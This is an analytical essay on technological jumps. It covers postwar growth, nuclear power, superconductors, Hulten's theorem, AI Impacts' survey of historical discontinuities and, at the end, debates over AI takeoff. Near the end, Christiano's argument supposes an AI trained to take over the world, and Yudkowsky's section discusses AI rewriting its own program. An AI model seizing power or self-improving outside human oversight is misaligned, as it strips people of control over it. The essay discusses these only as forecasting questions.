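### Why growth was fast from 1950 to 1973

Nuclear power arrived too late to explain the fast growth. Reactors first supplied electricity in the mid-1950s, but they did not contribute significantly to world supply until the 1970s and 1980s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). International Energy Agency (IEA) figures put their share at about 3% in 1973. World economic growth slowed just as nuclear power was becoming a significant source of electricity.

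Countries that adopted nuclear power earlier did not consistently grow faster, either. Britain opened the first industrial-scale nuclear power station in 1956, yet its economy grew by 2.93% a year between 1950 and 1973, the slowest rate among the twelve main Western European economies in Maddison's data. Japan's economy grew more than three times as fast, although the country had no commercial reactor until 1966.

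Economic historians mostly attribute the fast growth of these years to recovery from the war and catching up with the United States. Temin (1997), in *The Golden Age of European growth*, reviewed three collections of essays and found general agreement that the growth began with reconstruction, but much less about why it ended.

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy had a theory that covers both. War destroys factories and railways, but most of the skills of the workforce survive. Output can then grow unusually fast until it returns to the level those skills can support, after which growth slows. *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* tests this theory against others with data that follow each country over time. Reconstruction explains most of the fast growth in the core industrialised countries of the West, and a growing labour force also helped a lot.

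Boltho describes the more common explanation, catch-up, in *Export-led growth or growth-led exports?* Europe had spare workers and could adopt technologies that American firms had developed in the first half of the century, so investment was high and output grew quickly. Crafts (2024) surveys these theories along with Barry Eichengreen's, in which unions accepted modest wage rises and, in return, firms invested the profits.

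None of these explanations requires a new scientific discovery, and catch-up relies on discoveries that had already been made. They also fit the table well. The United States had little damage to repair and no country to catch up with, and its growth sped up much less than Europe's or Japan's.

Nuclear weapons probably did little for growth. It isn't clear that they made explosive power cheaper at first, and the United States had spent more than $5 trillion on them by the late 1990s, according to a Brookings Institution estimate quoted by AI Impacts. If they prevented a third world war, they may have protected a great deal of output, but nobody can tell that from the growth figures.

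### Nuclear power today

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen to 9%, its lowest in four decades, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). The share fell because total electricity supply grew faster than nuclear output, which reached a record in 2025. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts that year's output at 2,702 terawatt-hours, and the IEA puts it at 2,850.

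Almost all the recent expansion of nuclear power has been in China. Over two decades, the world opened 104 reactors and closed 101. China opened 51 and closed none, so the rest of the world opened 53 and closed 101. The world had 404 operating reactors at the start of 2026, 34 fewer than at the peak in 2002, according to RenewEconomy.

Nuclear power shows signs of a revival in 2026. Builders started work on eleven reactors in 2025, nine of them in China, and only two of the past 40 years had more starts. Japan has restarted old reactors, and many governments have promised to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The World Nuclear Association says builders would have to start about six times as many reactors each year by the mid-2030s to meet that target.

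Forecasts for the next few years are much more modest. The IEA expects nuclear output of 3,279 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026). That is growth of 2.8% a year, roughly as fast as the world's total electricity supply has grown over the past decade. If total supply keeps growing at that rate, nuclear power's share would hardly increase.

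### Ceramic superconductors on the market

Ceramic superconductors remain a tiny business almost forty years after their discovery. The first problem was making wire. The ceramics are brittle, and current passes poorly between crystal grains unless the grains line up to within a few degrees. Manufacturers now coat a metal strip with layers that make the crystals line up, then add a layer of ceramic a micrometre or two thick. The tape carries very large currents, but it costs far more to make than ordinary wire.

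In the early 2010s Conectus, a European industry group, estimated that the world spent about €5 billion a year on equipment containing superconductors. Ceramics made up only a percent or two of this. Most of the money went on hospital MRI scanners, the most successful use of superconductivity, which owe almost nothing to the ceramic breakthrough of 1986 and 1987. Their magnets use niobium-titanium, a metal alloy that dates from the early 1960s and has to be cooled with liquid helium.

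Sales of ceramic tape have grown quickly from a very low base. Shanghai Superconductor, one of the largest producers, reported when it applied to sell shares that its revenue had risen from about 36 million yuan in 2022 to about 240 million yuan (roughly $33 million) in 2024. American Superconductor, founded in 1987 to sell the new materials, had revenue of about $223 million in the year to March 2025, but most of that came from conventional power equipment.

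Electricity companies have tried superconducting cables mainly in cities, where a thin cable can carry as much power as several ordinary ones. A cable in Essen, Germany, went into service in 2014, and a longer one in Shanghai followed in 2021. Each is only about a kilometre long. The cables need constant cooling, so they usually make sense only where space is very expensive.

The largest new source of demand is research on fusion power. The usual ring-shaped fusion reactors hold hot gas in place with magnets. For a given size, their power output rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field could give about sixteen times the output. In September 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems ran a large magnet, made with 267 kilometres of ceramic tape, at 20 tesla, well above what niobium-titanium magnets can reach.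 In January 2026 the company announced that it had installed the first of 18 such magnets in SPARC, its demonstration reactor near Boston.

No fusion plant sells electricity yet, but if fusion becomes a cheap source of power, ceramic superconductors will be part of the reason. Even if sales of the ceramics came to $1 billion a year, they would be less than a thousandth of one percent of world output.

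### Hulten's theorem

Economists have a simple rule for estimating how much an improvement in one industry adds to the whole economy. The economist Charles Hulten proved it in 1978:

Δ*Y*/*Y* ≈ *s* × Δ*A*/*A*

Here *Y* is the economy's output, *A* is the industry's productivity, and *s* is the industry's sales divided by total output. Suppose electricity companies sell $3 worth of power for every $100 of the economy's output, and they become 10% more productive. They can supply the same power with about 10% less labour, fuel and equipment, which saves about 30 cents. Other industries can use what the electricity companies no longer need, so total output rises by about 0.3%.

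The rule uses an industry's sales instead of its own contribution to output because a more productive industry also saves on what it buys from other industries. If markets work efficiently and the change is small, no other feature of the supplier network affects the result.

The rule gives a rough upper bound for nuclear power. In 1996 American customers spent about $212 billion on electricity, or 2.6% of GDP, according to the US Energy Information Administration. If that percentage was the same worldwide, nuclear power, which supplied 17.5% of the world's electricity, accounted for about 0.46% of world output.

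If this electricity would have cost twice as much without fission, which is a very generous assumption, fission saved 0.46% of output. Hulten's rule holds labour and capital fixed, so it leaves out extra investment, which might raise the gain by about half, to 0.7%. Spread over the 40 years from 1956 to 1996, that adds less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. This is about as little as steam added in Britain before 1830, whereas world growth rose by three percentage points after 1950.

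Hulten's rule is an approximation, and it can be badly wrong for large changes. Electricity makes up a small share of spending, but most of the economy would stop without it. In 2019 the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the rule to large shocks and showed that when an input is hard to replace, losing a lot of it does more damage than the original rule predicts. Their correction almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shock on world output.

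Large improvements in such an input help less than the rule predicts. As energy gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so each further improvement is worth less. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the economist Charles Jones, who says growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". But if people find so many new uses for cheap energy that they spend a larger share of their income on it, each further improvement is worth more. The claim that fission could have transformed the economy depends on this possibility.

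### Could fission have done more?

The engineer J. Storrs Hall makes that claim in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He points out that American energy use per person rose for a very long time, then stopped rising in the 1970s. He thinks fission could have continued that trend, making travel far faster and incomes much higher, if regulation and public hostility to new technology had not stopped it.

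Some good evidence supports his view. American reactors got cheaper to build until about 1967. In a 2017 paper, Peter Lang calculated that nuclear power would now cost about a tenth as much if costs had kept falling at the early rate. Instead, reactors finished in the 1980s often cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those begun in the late 1960s. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that changing safety rules had roughly quadrupled the cost of an American plant within about a decade.

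The early fall in costs overstates how much cheaper reactors became to build, though. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold several plants at fixed prices to win customers and lost heavily on them, so some of the cheapest reactors cost more to build than their buyers paid.

Regulation also explains only part of the later rise. In a 2020 paper, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that over half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from things other than the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only one of the reasons. Some of the extra supervision was a response to regulators, so the two causes are hard to separate.

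Comparing countries with different rules is a better test. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, including the United States, and found that costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries than in the United States.

Nuclear construction costs rose even in France, where conditions should have been close to ideal. A single state-owned company built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, the government strongly supported it, and opponents had few ways to cause delays. The French national auditors put construction costs at about €1,070 per kilowatt for Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, and about €2,060 for Chooz, which opened around 2000, both in 2010 prices. Flamanville 3, which joined the grid in December 2024, twelve years late, cost about four times its original budget.

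South Korea did better, with costs falling by about half between the early 1970s and the late 2000s in Lovering's data, probably because the same companies kept building similar reactors. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and others objected that these figures leave out interest and that the Korean numbers come from the industry itself. Korean investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts. But even if the figures are right, costs fell by only about 2% a year, and a tenfold fall at that rate would take more than a century.

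So Hall seems right that the United States made nuclear power much more expensive than it had to be. But no country has come near the continuing fall in costs that his argument depends on. He could reply that none of them is a fair test, because France and South Korea both began with American designs and all three countries follow similar international radiation standards. The Soviet Union had much weaker safety rules and built reactors without full containment buildings. It still didn't get a nuclear boom, and one of those reactors exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

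By 1990 France got about three-quarters of its electricity from fission, far more than its neighbours. But between 1973 and 2001 its economy grew no faster than that of Western Europe as a whole, at 2.20% a year compared with 2.21%.

French nuclear power was never extremely cheap, so Hall's case needs a more extreme example. Suppose that fission had made all energy ten times cheaper over 30 years, starting in 1970, when Americans spent about 8% of GDP on energy. The effect depends on how easily people can use energy in place of other things, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. The same kind of formula that Hanson used for growth modes gives the new level of output as a multiple of the old:

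[0.92 + 0.08 × 10^(*σ* − 1)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

At *σ* = 1 the formula breaks down, but its limit is 10^0.08.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Total gain in output | Extra growth a year for 30 years | Energy's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 8% | 0.25 points | 1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.4 points | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 points | 8% |
| 2 | 72% | 1.8 points | 47% |

Only the last row looks like a new growth mode, and in that row people spend almost half their income on energy. But American spending on energy fell from over 13% of GDP around 1980 to about 6% in the late 1990s as oil prices dropped, which suggests an elasticity below 1. Flying cars and other new uses might raise that share. Even a tenfold fall in the cost of reactors would reduce electricity bills by much less than tenfold, since a large part of each bill pays for the grid.

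Even in the last row, the extra growth stops after 30 years unless energy keeps getting cheaper. Still, a 10 or 20% gain in output would have been worth a great deal, so Hall could be right that bad regulation was costly even if he is wrong about the growth rate.

### What a breakthrough needs to move a whole economy

Electricity is a useful comparison because the first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, about half a century before the one break that Philippon found in American productivity. During that time, electricity became much cheaper, and firms in nearly every industry found uses for it. Factory owners could put a small motor on each machine instead of driving them all from one steam engine, and then rearrange the building around the work. Fission mostly offered another way to make the same electricity, so a factory benefits from it only if nuclear power is cheaper or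 more reliable than power from coal.

Wide use and falling costs can raise output a lot, but the boost to growth eventually ends as the new technology replaces the old one everywhere. For growth to stay faster, the technology also has to help people find further improvements. This is difficult because ideas seem to be getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation discusses a 2020 estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, and an invention that doubled every researcher's productivity once would offset only 13 years of decline.

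Fission and superconductivity gave researchers in some fields valuable tools. Reactors made radioactive carbon cheap enough for biologists to trace chemical reactions inside plants, and superconducting magnets, mostly metallic ones, let chemists work out the structures of large molecules. These tools did much less for researchers trying to improve an engine, a crop or a reactor, and neither breakthrough sped up the discovery of new technologies the way growing populations did in Kremer's model.

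## The survey of technological jumps, 2014 to 2022

AI Impacts collected as many possible jumps as it could, in addition to fission and the ceramics, to find out how often jumps happen and what accompanies them. It measured them all in the same way. It posted its first results online in February 2015 and published its main findings in April 2020.

### How AI Impacts chose and measured its cases

The researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora and searched online images for graphs with sudden steps. They also offered between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They collected about ninety suggestions and had not finished with around fifty of them by the end of 2019.

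A suggestion such as "the cotton gin" doesn't specify what to measure, which could be the cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries. The researchers picked measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They left out measures contrived to contain one, such as AI Impacts' example of the amount of seltzer a particular shop delivered each week to Grace's street.

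This produced 38 trends in 21 areas. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her 2020 report and 38 in its summary. The figure of 38 fits her percentages better, since the 20 trends with jumps are 53% of 38 but 54% of 37.

For each new record, the researchers chose a stretch of past data that looked like a single trend and calculated the average rate of progress between its first and last points. They excluded a record if it had fewer than two earlier points, or if they suspected data were missing just before it.

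They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events. Of these, 39 were large (a hundred years or more), and 14 of those were also robust, meaning clear departures from the earlier trend. The 14 came from only ten events, because one event can cause a jump on several measures. Grace expected the data to contain many small errors, but said she would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten.

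### Ten events worth a century of progress

The table lists the ten events, with the size of each jump and what happened to the same record afterwards.

| Event | Record | Jump in years | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Four taller pyramids in about a century, then nothing taller for almost 4,000 years |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | No longer ship until 1899 |
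| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable failed within weeks; a much faster one followed in 1866 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | No other jump found before 1929 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Next jump in 1942, from a rocket |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | From 106 knots to 1,569 by 1974 |
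| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 | 20% longer by 1937, then almost no change for 40 years |
| Fission bombs, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 | Very fast gains until about 1960 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 | Little or no gain |
| Yttrium copper oxide, 1987 | Critical temperature | 140 | Fast gains until 1988, then slow |

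Some of these jumps seem to have happened more because people wanted them than because they had just learned how to make them. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired its shells about 25 miles into the air. The shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city, but it only needed to frighten Parisians. Grace thinks engineers may have been able to build such a gun for some time before anyone thought it worth doing.

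The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. Iron made a ship of this size possible. The longest wooden warships of the period measured 335 feet and strained under their own length, while the *Great Eastern* measured 692 feet. But there were never enough passengers for the route. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports that the ship took in $120,000 from its first American venture, although its owners had expected $700,000.

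In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere independently estimated the ship's jump at 41 years, about a tenth of AI Impacts' figure. He counted the years until somebody built a longer ship. Ships lengthened much faster in the late nineteenth century than before, so an increase that would have taken about four centuries at the old rate took four decades.

### Flight, the missile and the crossing pattern

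The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record for an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But the first planes could fly only a few hundred feet, and by the time one could cross the ocean, planes were far faster than liners.

Grace describes this as a more general pattern. A new method improves faster than the old one, but it can't enter the record until it passes some minimum, in this case the range needed to cross an ocean. All its earlier progress then enters the record at once.

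A simple formula gives the size of the resulting jump. Suppose that the two methods are equally good when the new one appears. The old method then improves by *o* a year and the new one by *n*, and the new one takes *w* years to reach the minimum range. When it enters the record, the jump in years is

*J* = *w*(*n*/*o* − 1)

If liners gain 0.2 knots a year, planes gain 5 knots a year, and planes take 16 years to reach the necessary range, the jump is 16 × 24 = 384 years. On an ocean that planes could cross after eight years, the jump would be 192 years. If they could cross from the start, there would be no jump, and the record would begin to rise faster. These numbers are invented, but they show that the size of the jump depends on the width of the ocean as well as the quality of the plane.

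The missile is a special case, because its range and speed are linked. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to reach the target. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees that lands at a distance *R* travels over the ground at

*v* = √(*gR*/2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 1,600 miles or so of the shortest Atlantic crossing, this gives about 7,000 knots. The fastest plane to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots.

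A slow missile therefore could not have set the record first. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the missile would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots to be less than a hundred years ahead of the trend. At that speed, it would have fallen into the sea within 300 km. The first successful intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, probably averaged around 10,000 knots.

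Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and anyone could calculate how fast a rocket had to go to cross an ocean. A jump in the overall record may therefore come from a smooth trend that few people were watching.

The first telegraph cable seems to fit the pattern too, since telegraphs were already in use on land. Four of the ten events in the table come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic, so an investigation that left out oceans would have found fewer events.

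### How common are jumps?

Large, robust jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year. But these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends.

For a trend typical of the 38, the chance of a large, robust jump in the next twenty years is about 2%. The chance that the trend will reach a given higher level through such a jump is about 14%, because a single jump accounts for so much progress.

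All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps when they chose the trends. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. The yearly rate also depends on the averaging method. When AI Impacts pooled the years from all the trends, the rate of jumps was only about 0.02% a year, because a few trends include thousands of years with very little data.

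The 38 trends also overlap. The Pyramid of Djoser counts as a jump in three measures of height, the *Great Eastern* in two measures of size, and the flight of 1919 in two measures of speed. Roughly half of the 88 jumps are in building heights and ship sizes. The British warship data alone contain 17, none of which would count if measured against a hyperbolic trend.

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a big jump, and guessed that about a third of those (8% of all 50) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Although his sample is better, his measurements are much rougher because he relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgment.

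Eight of his fifty technologies were also among AI Impacts' cases. He thought seven of them had plausibly seen a big jump, but AI Impacts had collected data and found a jump in only three. So even 24% may be too high, though AI Impacts may have missed some real jumps because nobody recorded the right figures at the time.

### Do breakthroughs cause jumps?

Only two of the ten events, the fission bomb and the yttrium ceramic, relied on newly discovered basic science. Telegraphs, planes and rockets had all existed for years before they crossed the Atlantic. The George Washington Bridge used a new theory about bridges, which allowed a much thinner deck than was usual on long suspension bridges, but the theory was not a discovery in physics.

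The claim has more support under a looser definition of a breakthrough. If a breakthrough is any new kind of device that takes over a record, then the first cable, the first flight and the missile also count, making five of the ten. AI Impacts took the flight as support for the idea that jumps go with more fundamental progress, because it was such a different way of crossing the ocean.

Sempere's study of the record time for a journey round the world also gives the looser version some support. Three of the four jumps he found came with new means of travel: liners and trains in 1870, aircraft in 1931 and Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft in 1961. The sizes of the jumps are very uncertain, though. Gagarin's flight was one year ahead of the trend if progress means hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally.

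But the looser definition also includes many more breakthroughs that caused no jump. The capacity of transatlantic cables grew smoothly as optical fibre replaced copper. Radio doesn't seem to have caused a jump in the speed of messages. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are poor, and some obscure earlier gins seem to have been much bigger advances.

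If new science made jumps likely, they should be common in measures close to basic physics, such as the energy of particle accelerators or the intensity of light. Grace found that the eight trends of this kind were not especially prone to jumps. In AI Impacts' figures, eight "technical features", apparently the same trends, averaged one jump each, while the 16 "product features", such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, averaged 4.6. Some product features have many more data points, and so more chances to show a jump, but half of the technical features had no jumps, compared with about a fifth of the product features.

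Penicillin is a good test because it was a fundamental breakthrough by almost any definition. AI Impacts looked for its effect on syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated. Syphilis deaths in the United States fell quickly in the 1940s, but the sharpest departure from the trend equaled only five years of progress. That departure came around 1940, two years before American manufacturers had made enough penicillin for even ten patients.

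Penicillin doesn't seem to have cured a larger share of the syphilis patients who completed their treatment, either. Doctors had previously injected compounds of arsenic and bismuth for about a year, and reported cure rates above 90%. Early results with penicillin were around 85%, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The old drugs were so toxic, and the treatment so long, that perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days. Its main advantage was thus that it saved time and reduced suffering, but AI Impacts found no good historical figures for either. Penicillin may also have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections, but the project did not examine this.

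Whether progress jumps seems to depend at least as much on the choice of measure as on the science. Grace guessed in 2015 that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, and the later data fit her guess. AI Impacts found two jumps, neither large, in six trends that measured roughly what a product was for, such as the cotton cleaned per worker per day. It found 73 jumps, 32 of them large, in 16 trends that measured product features, which are useful but not the product's main purpose.

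### Do jumps start faster growth?

Fifteen of the trends had sharp changes of rate, and in 14 of those the changes coincided with jumps. Grace concluded that further fast progress is much more likely than usual after a jump.

A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know what share of jumps come with a change of rate. The figure of 14 out of 15 is instead the share of rate changes that came with jumps. The link still looks strong when whole trends are compared. At least 14 of the 20 trends with a jump had a sharp change of rate, compared with at most one of the 18 without a jump. However, the 20 trends had 88 jumps between them. If only one jump in each of the 14 trends marked a new rate, the chance for any given jump would be 14 out of 88, or 16%. The real figure could be much higher, but the published totals can't show how much.

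Some of the link also comes from how AI Impacts measures jumps. As in the earlier lamp example, a change of rate can look like a jump if the next data point comes late. The formula for the crossing pattern also gives the size of this false jump, where *w* is now the time between the change of rate and the next data point.

In Western Europe, for example, the number of books produced in a century had been doubling every 104 years, and after the invention of the printing press it doubled every 43 years. For exponential growth, *n*/*o* is the ratio of the growth rates, which is about 2.4 here. If the data points are 100 years apart, this change alone can produce an apparent jump of about 140 years. AI Impacts measured large jumps in book production after the press, but Grace did not find them very surprising, because the data are noisy and the points are 50 or 100 years apart.

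Frequent data don't always solve the problem. The yearly gain in the airspeed record rose eightfold in 1956, so a gap of only a year and a half between data points would have been enough to produce a false ten-year jump. Large changes in rate are therefore likely to appear in the survey alongside jumps, whether or not the jumps are real.

The selection of cases may also have made the link look stronger, because people are more likely to remember and suggest a jump that led to further progress. Few would think of an oversized machine that nobody copied, unless it was as spectacular as the *Great Eastern*. But the researchers also collected suggestions of technologies that had merely improved fast, so it is hard to tell how much the selection matters.

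Examining what followed each of the ten large jumps avoids some of these problems, although ten is a small number. In about half the cases, the record kept rising much faster than it had before the jump. This happened after the first pyramid, the first cable, the first flight, the fission bomb and the yttrium ceramic. None of these periods of faster growth has lasted to the present. Fast growth continued for about 15 years in explosives and about a year in superconductors. Planes set faster Atlantic crossing times for 55 years, until an American spy plane set a record in 1974 that no aircraft has since beaten.

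The pyramids are the most extreme case. The tallest structures took about seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and about a century later the tallest pyramid reached 146.5. Anyone measuring progress at that point would have seen both a huge jump and a huge change in the rate of growth. But nobody built anything taller until 1311, when the central spire of Lincoln Cathedral was finished at 525 feet (160 metres), according to Ott, a writer for History.com. Over those 3,900 years, the record rose by about 35 centimetres a century, only about three times as fast as before Djoser.

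The burst may have ended partly because a pyramid twice as tall needs about eight times as much stone. The Egyptians had learned to build very large stone monuments, but their method did not reduce the resources needed for the next one. A commenter on Korzekwa's 2022 post concluded that building height "really didn't track underlying tech at all".

### Korzekwa's patterns

Korzekwa, who worked on the survey, returned to its cases in 2022 to look for patterns in how major new technologies arrive. He considered only advances that depended on new technical abilities, such as flight, the laser and the transistor, and left out most record ships and buildings. This made him more likely to find lasting progress after an advance, because it excluded the pyramids and the *Great Eastern*.

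Progress usually sped up in these cases. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. The maximum intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, then about every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Doubling at that rate for 15 years gives a billionfold increase, compared with less than threefold at the old rate.

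Korzekwa suggests that the first version of a technology leaves many easy improvements undone, and that people learn quickly once they have something to work with. This explains a burst of progress better than a long period of faster growth, and he was unsure why steamships and telecommunications kept improving quickly for so long. He names computer hardware as a clear exception, since it has improved at a very steady rate even when one underlying technology replaced another.

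Growth also sped up without a jump in telecommunications. Engineers measure a communication line's performance by multiplying the data it carries per second by the distance. This figure doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards, but AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress.

Apart from the bomb, nearly all the first versions in Korzekwa's cases were poor. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too faint to photograph for publication. This may be one reason so many famous inventions caused no jump when they appeared.

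Another reason is that progress had often sped up before the famous invention arrived. The laser followed the argon flash, an explosive light source from the 1940s that was about a thousand years ahead of the trend, although Grace did not consider that jump robust. The trend was already steep when the laser arrived. Korzekwa admits that this pattern may simply reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 1950.

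He thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. The last pattern is that experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody does it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. The team behind the first transatlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and this disagreement eventually led to the cable's failure.

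## The dispute over whether AI will jump as the bomb did

AI experts disagree about the takeoff, the transition from AI that speeds up research and the economy a little to AI that speeds them up enormously. Their disagreement is much like the one among the telegraph engineers, and several of them base arguments on the atomic bomb. Most expect the takeoff around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

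### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

In late 2008 Hanson debated the takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. Hanson expected something like his earlier growth modes, with many AI systems growing together, while Yudkowsky expected one system to far outpace everything else. Their collected posts fill a book of more than 350 pages.

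Yudkowsky's main reason was feedback. In *Hard takeoff* (2008) he compares an investor who spends the interest on a bond with one who buys more bonds. The first investor's gains follow *y* = *mt*, a straight line. The second's follow

d*y*/d*t* = *my*

which gives exponential growth. People have improved their technology for thousands of years with much the same brains, but an AI that rewrote its own program would be reinvesting its gains. Yudkowsky thought that such a process would either peter out or become extremely fast. For anything in between, each improvement would have to make the next one harder by just the right amount.

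A commenter objected that *m* can have any value. At 2% a year, the reinvested money takes 35 years to double, so feedback alone doesn't make growth fast. Yudkowsky told another critic that timescales of months to years are a narrow band of all those possible, so a self-improving AI would probably progress faster or slower than that. The critic answered that AI starts out inside that band, because people do all the early work on it and build its hardware. This seems a good reply for the early stages of a takeoff, but we can infer little from it about the later ones.

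Yudkowsky took his comparison with fission from Fermi's pile in Chicago. According to his *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Fermi calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. At a multiplication factor of 0.9994 the reaction would level off, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. Anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong.

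For AI, the equivalent of *k* is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky warned that the comparison is inexact. A uranium pile repeats the same reaction, whereas a program has to find a new improvement each time, so nobody can calculate its growth the way Fermi calculated the pile's.

The pile also shows that crossing a threshold doesn't by itself make growth fast. At a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. That took two minutes in Chicago because the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. If each generation of AI improvements took a month, doubling at the same *k* would take 96 years. An AI explosion therefore needs a *k* well above 1, very short generations, or both.

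Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet only humans build cities. In *Hard takeoff* he wrote that this "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, where a few final changes to a design might make it far more capable. But he noted that the two lineages had been separate long enough for many changes to add up, and that the argument might not apply to machines built by programmers.

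*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* favours the idea of many changes, each of which made the next more likely. In its account of farming, settled farmers traded repeatedly, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. On this view, no single breakthrough has to produce the whole acceleration.

### The bomb and the pile

In 2015 Grace pointed out that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to confuse the leap in explosive power from TNT to the first atomic bombs with the change in a single pile of uranium from almost inert to self-sustaining. Yudkowsky compared AI to the pile, but nuclear weapons are famous as a technological jump because of the bomb's leap over TNT.

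The two events suggest different things about AI:

- If AI resembles the bomb, the first AGI will be far better than any earlier system on the day it works. The record for some important ability will jump, and progress afterwards may be fast or slow.
- If AI resembles the pile, no record need jump when AI crosses the threshold. The rate of progress will change instead, because AI will now be driving its own improvement. Researchers who measure how much AI already contributes to AI research may see the threshold coming.

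Grace thought the bomb's leap came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and she saw no obvious equivalent in AI. Chemical explosives also rely on chain reactions, so a chain reaction alone can't explain why the bomb was so much stronger. The need for a critical mass could explain at most a tiny part of the leap. The first bomb exploded less than seven years after physicists learned of fission. Even if explosives had improved steadily over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

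Her argument doesn't rule out a jump in AI, but it implies that the bomb's jump is evidence for one only if somebody can identify a similar gap. The best candidate is the difference between apes and humans.

### A slightly worse version, slightly earlier

In 2018, Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a jump. He argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology slightly earlier, and that a slightly worse AGI would be nearly as useful. Weaker AI should therefore have already transformed the world by the time AGI arrives. He thought this reasoning had a very good record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, and said he would be fairly convinced of a jump in AI if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for the bomb.

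He also used investment to make the point. If a company could raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half that sum to train one that could only transform the world.

Christiano made a testable prediction that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, twice Japan's rate between 1950 and 1973.

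The test separates the two accounts of economic history quite well. On a hyperbola with exponent *b*, each doubling takes 2^(−*b*) times as long as the one before, so a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling if *b* is 2 or less. Roodman estimated *b* at 0.55 and Kremer at 1.22. A new growth mode with a doubling time of two weeks, as Hanson's paper suggested, would fail the test even if it took over as gradually as industry did in his model. Christiano is thus close to forecasting that the single accelerating curve will continue.

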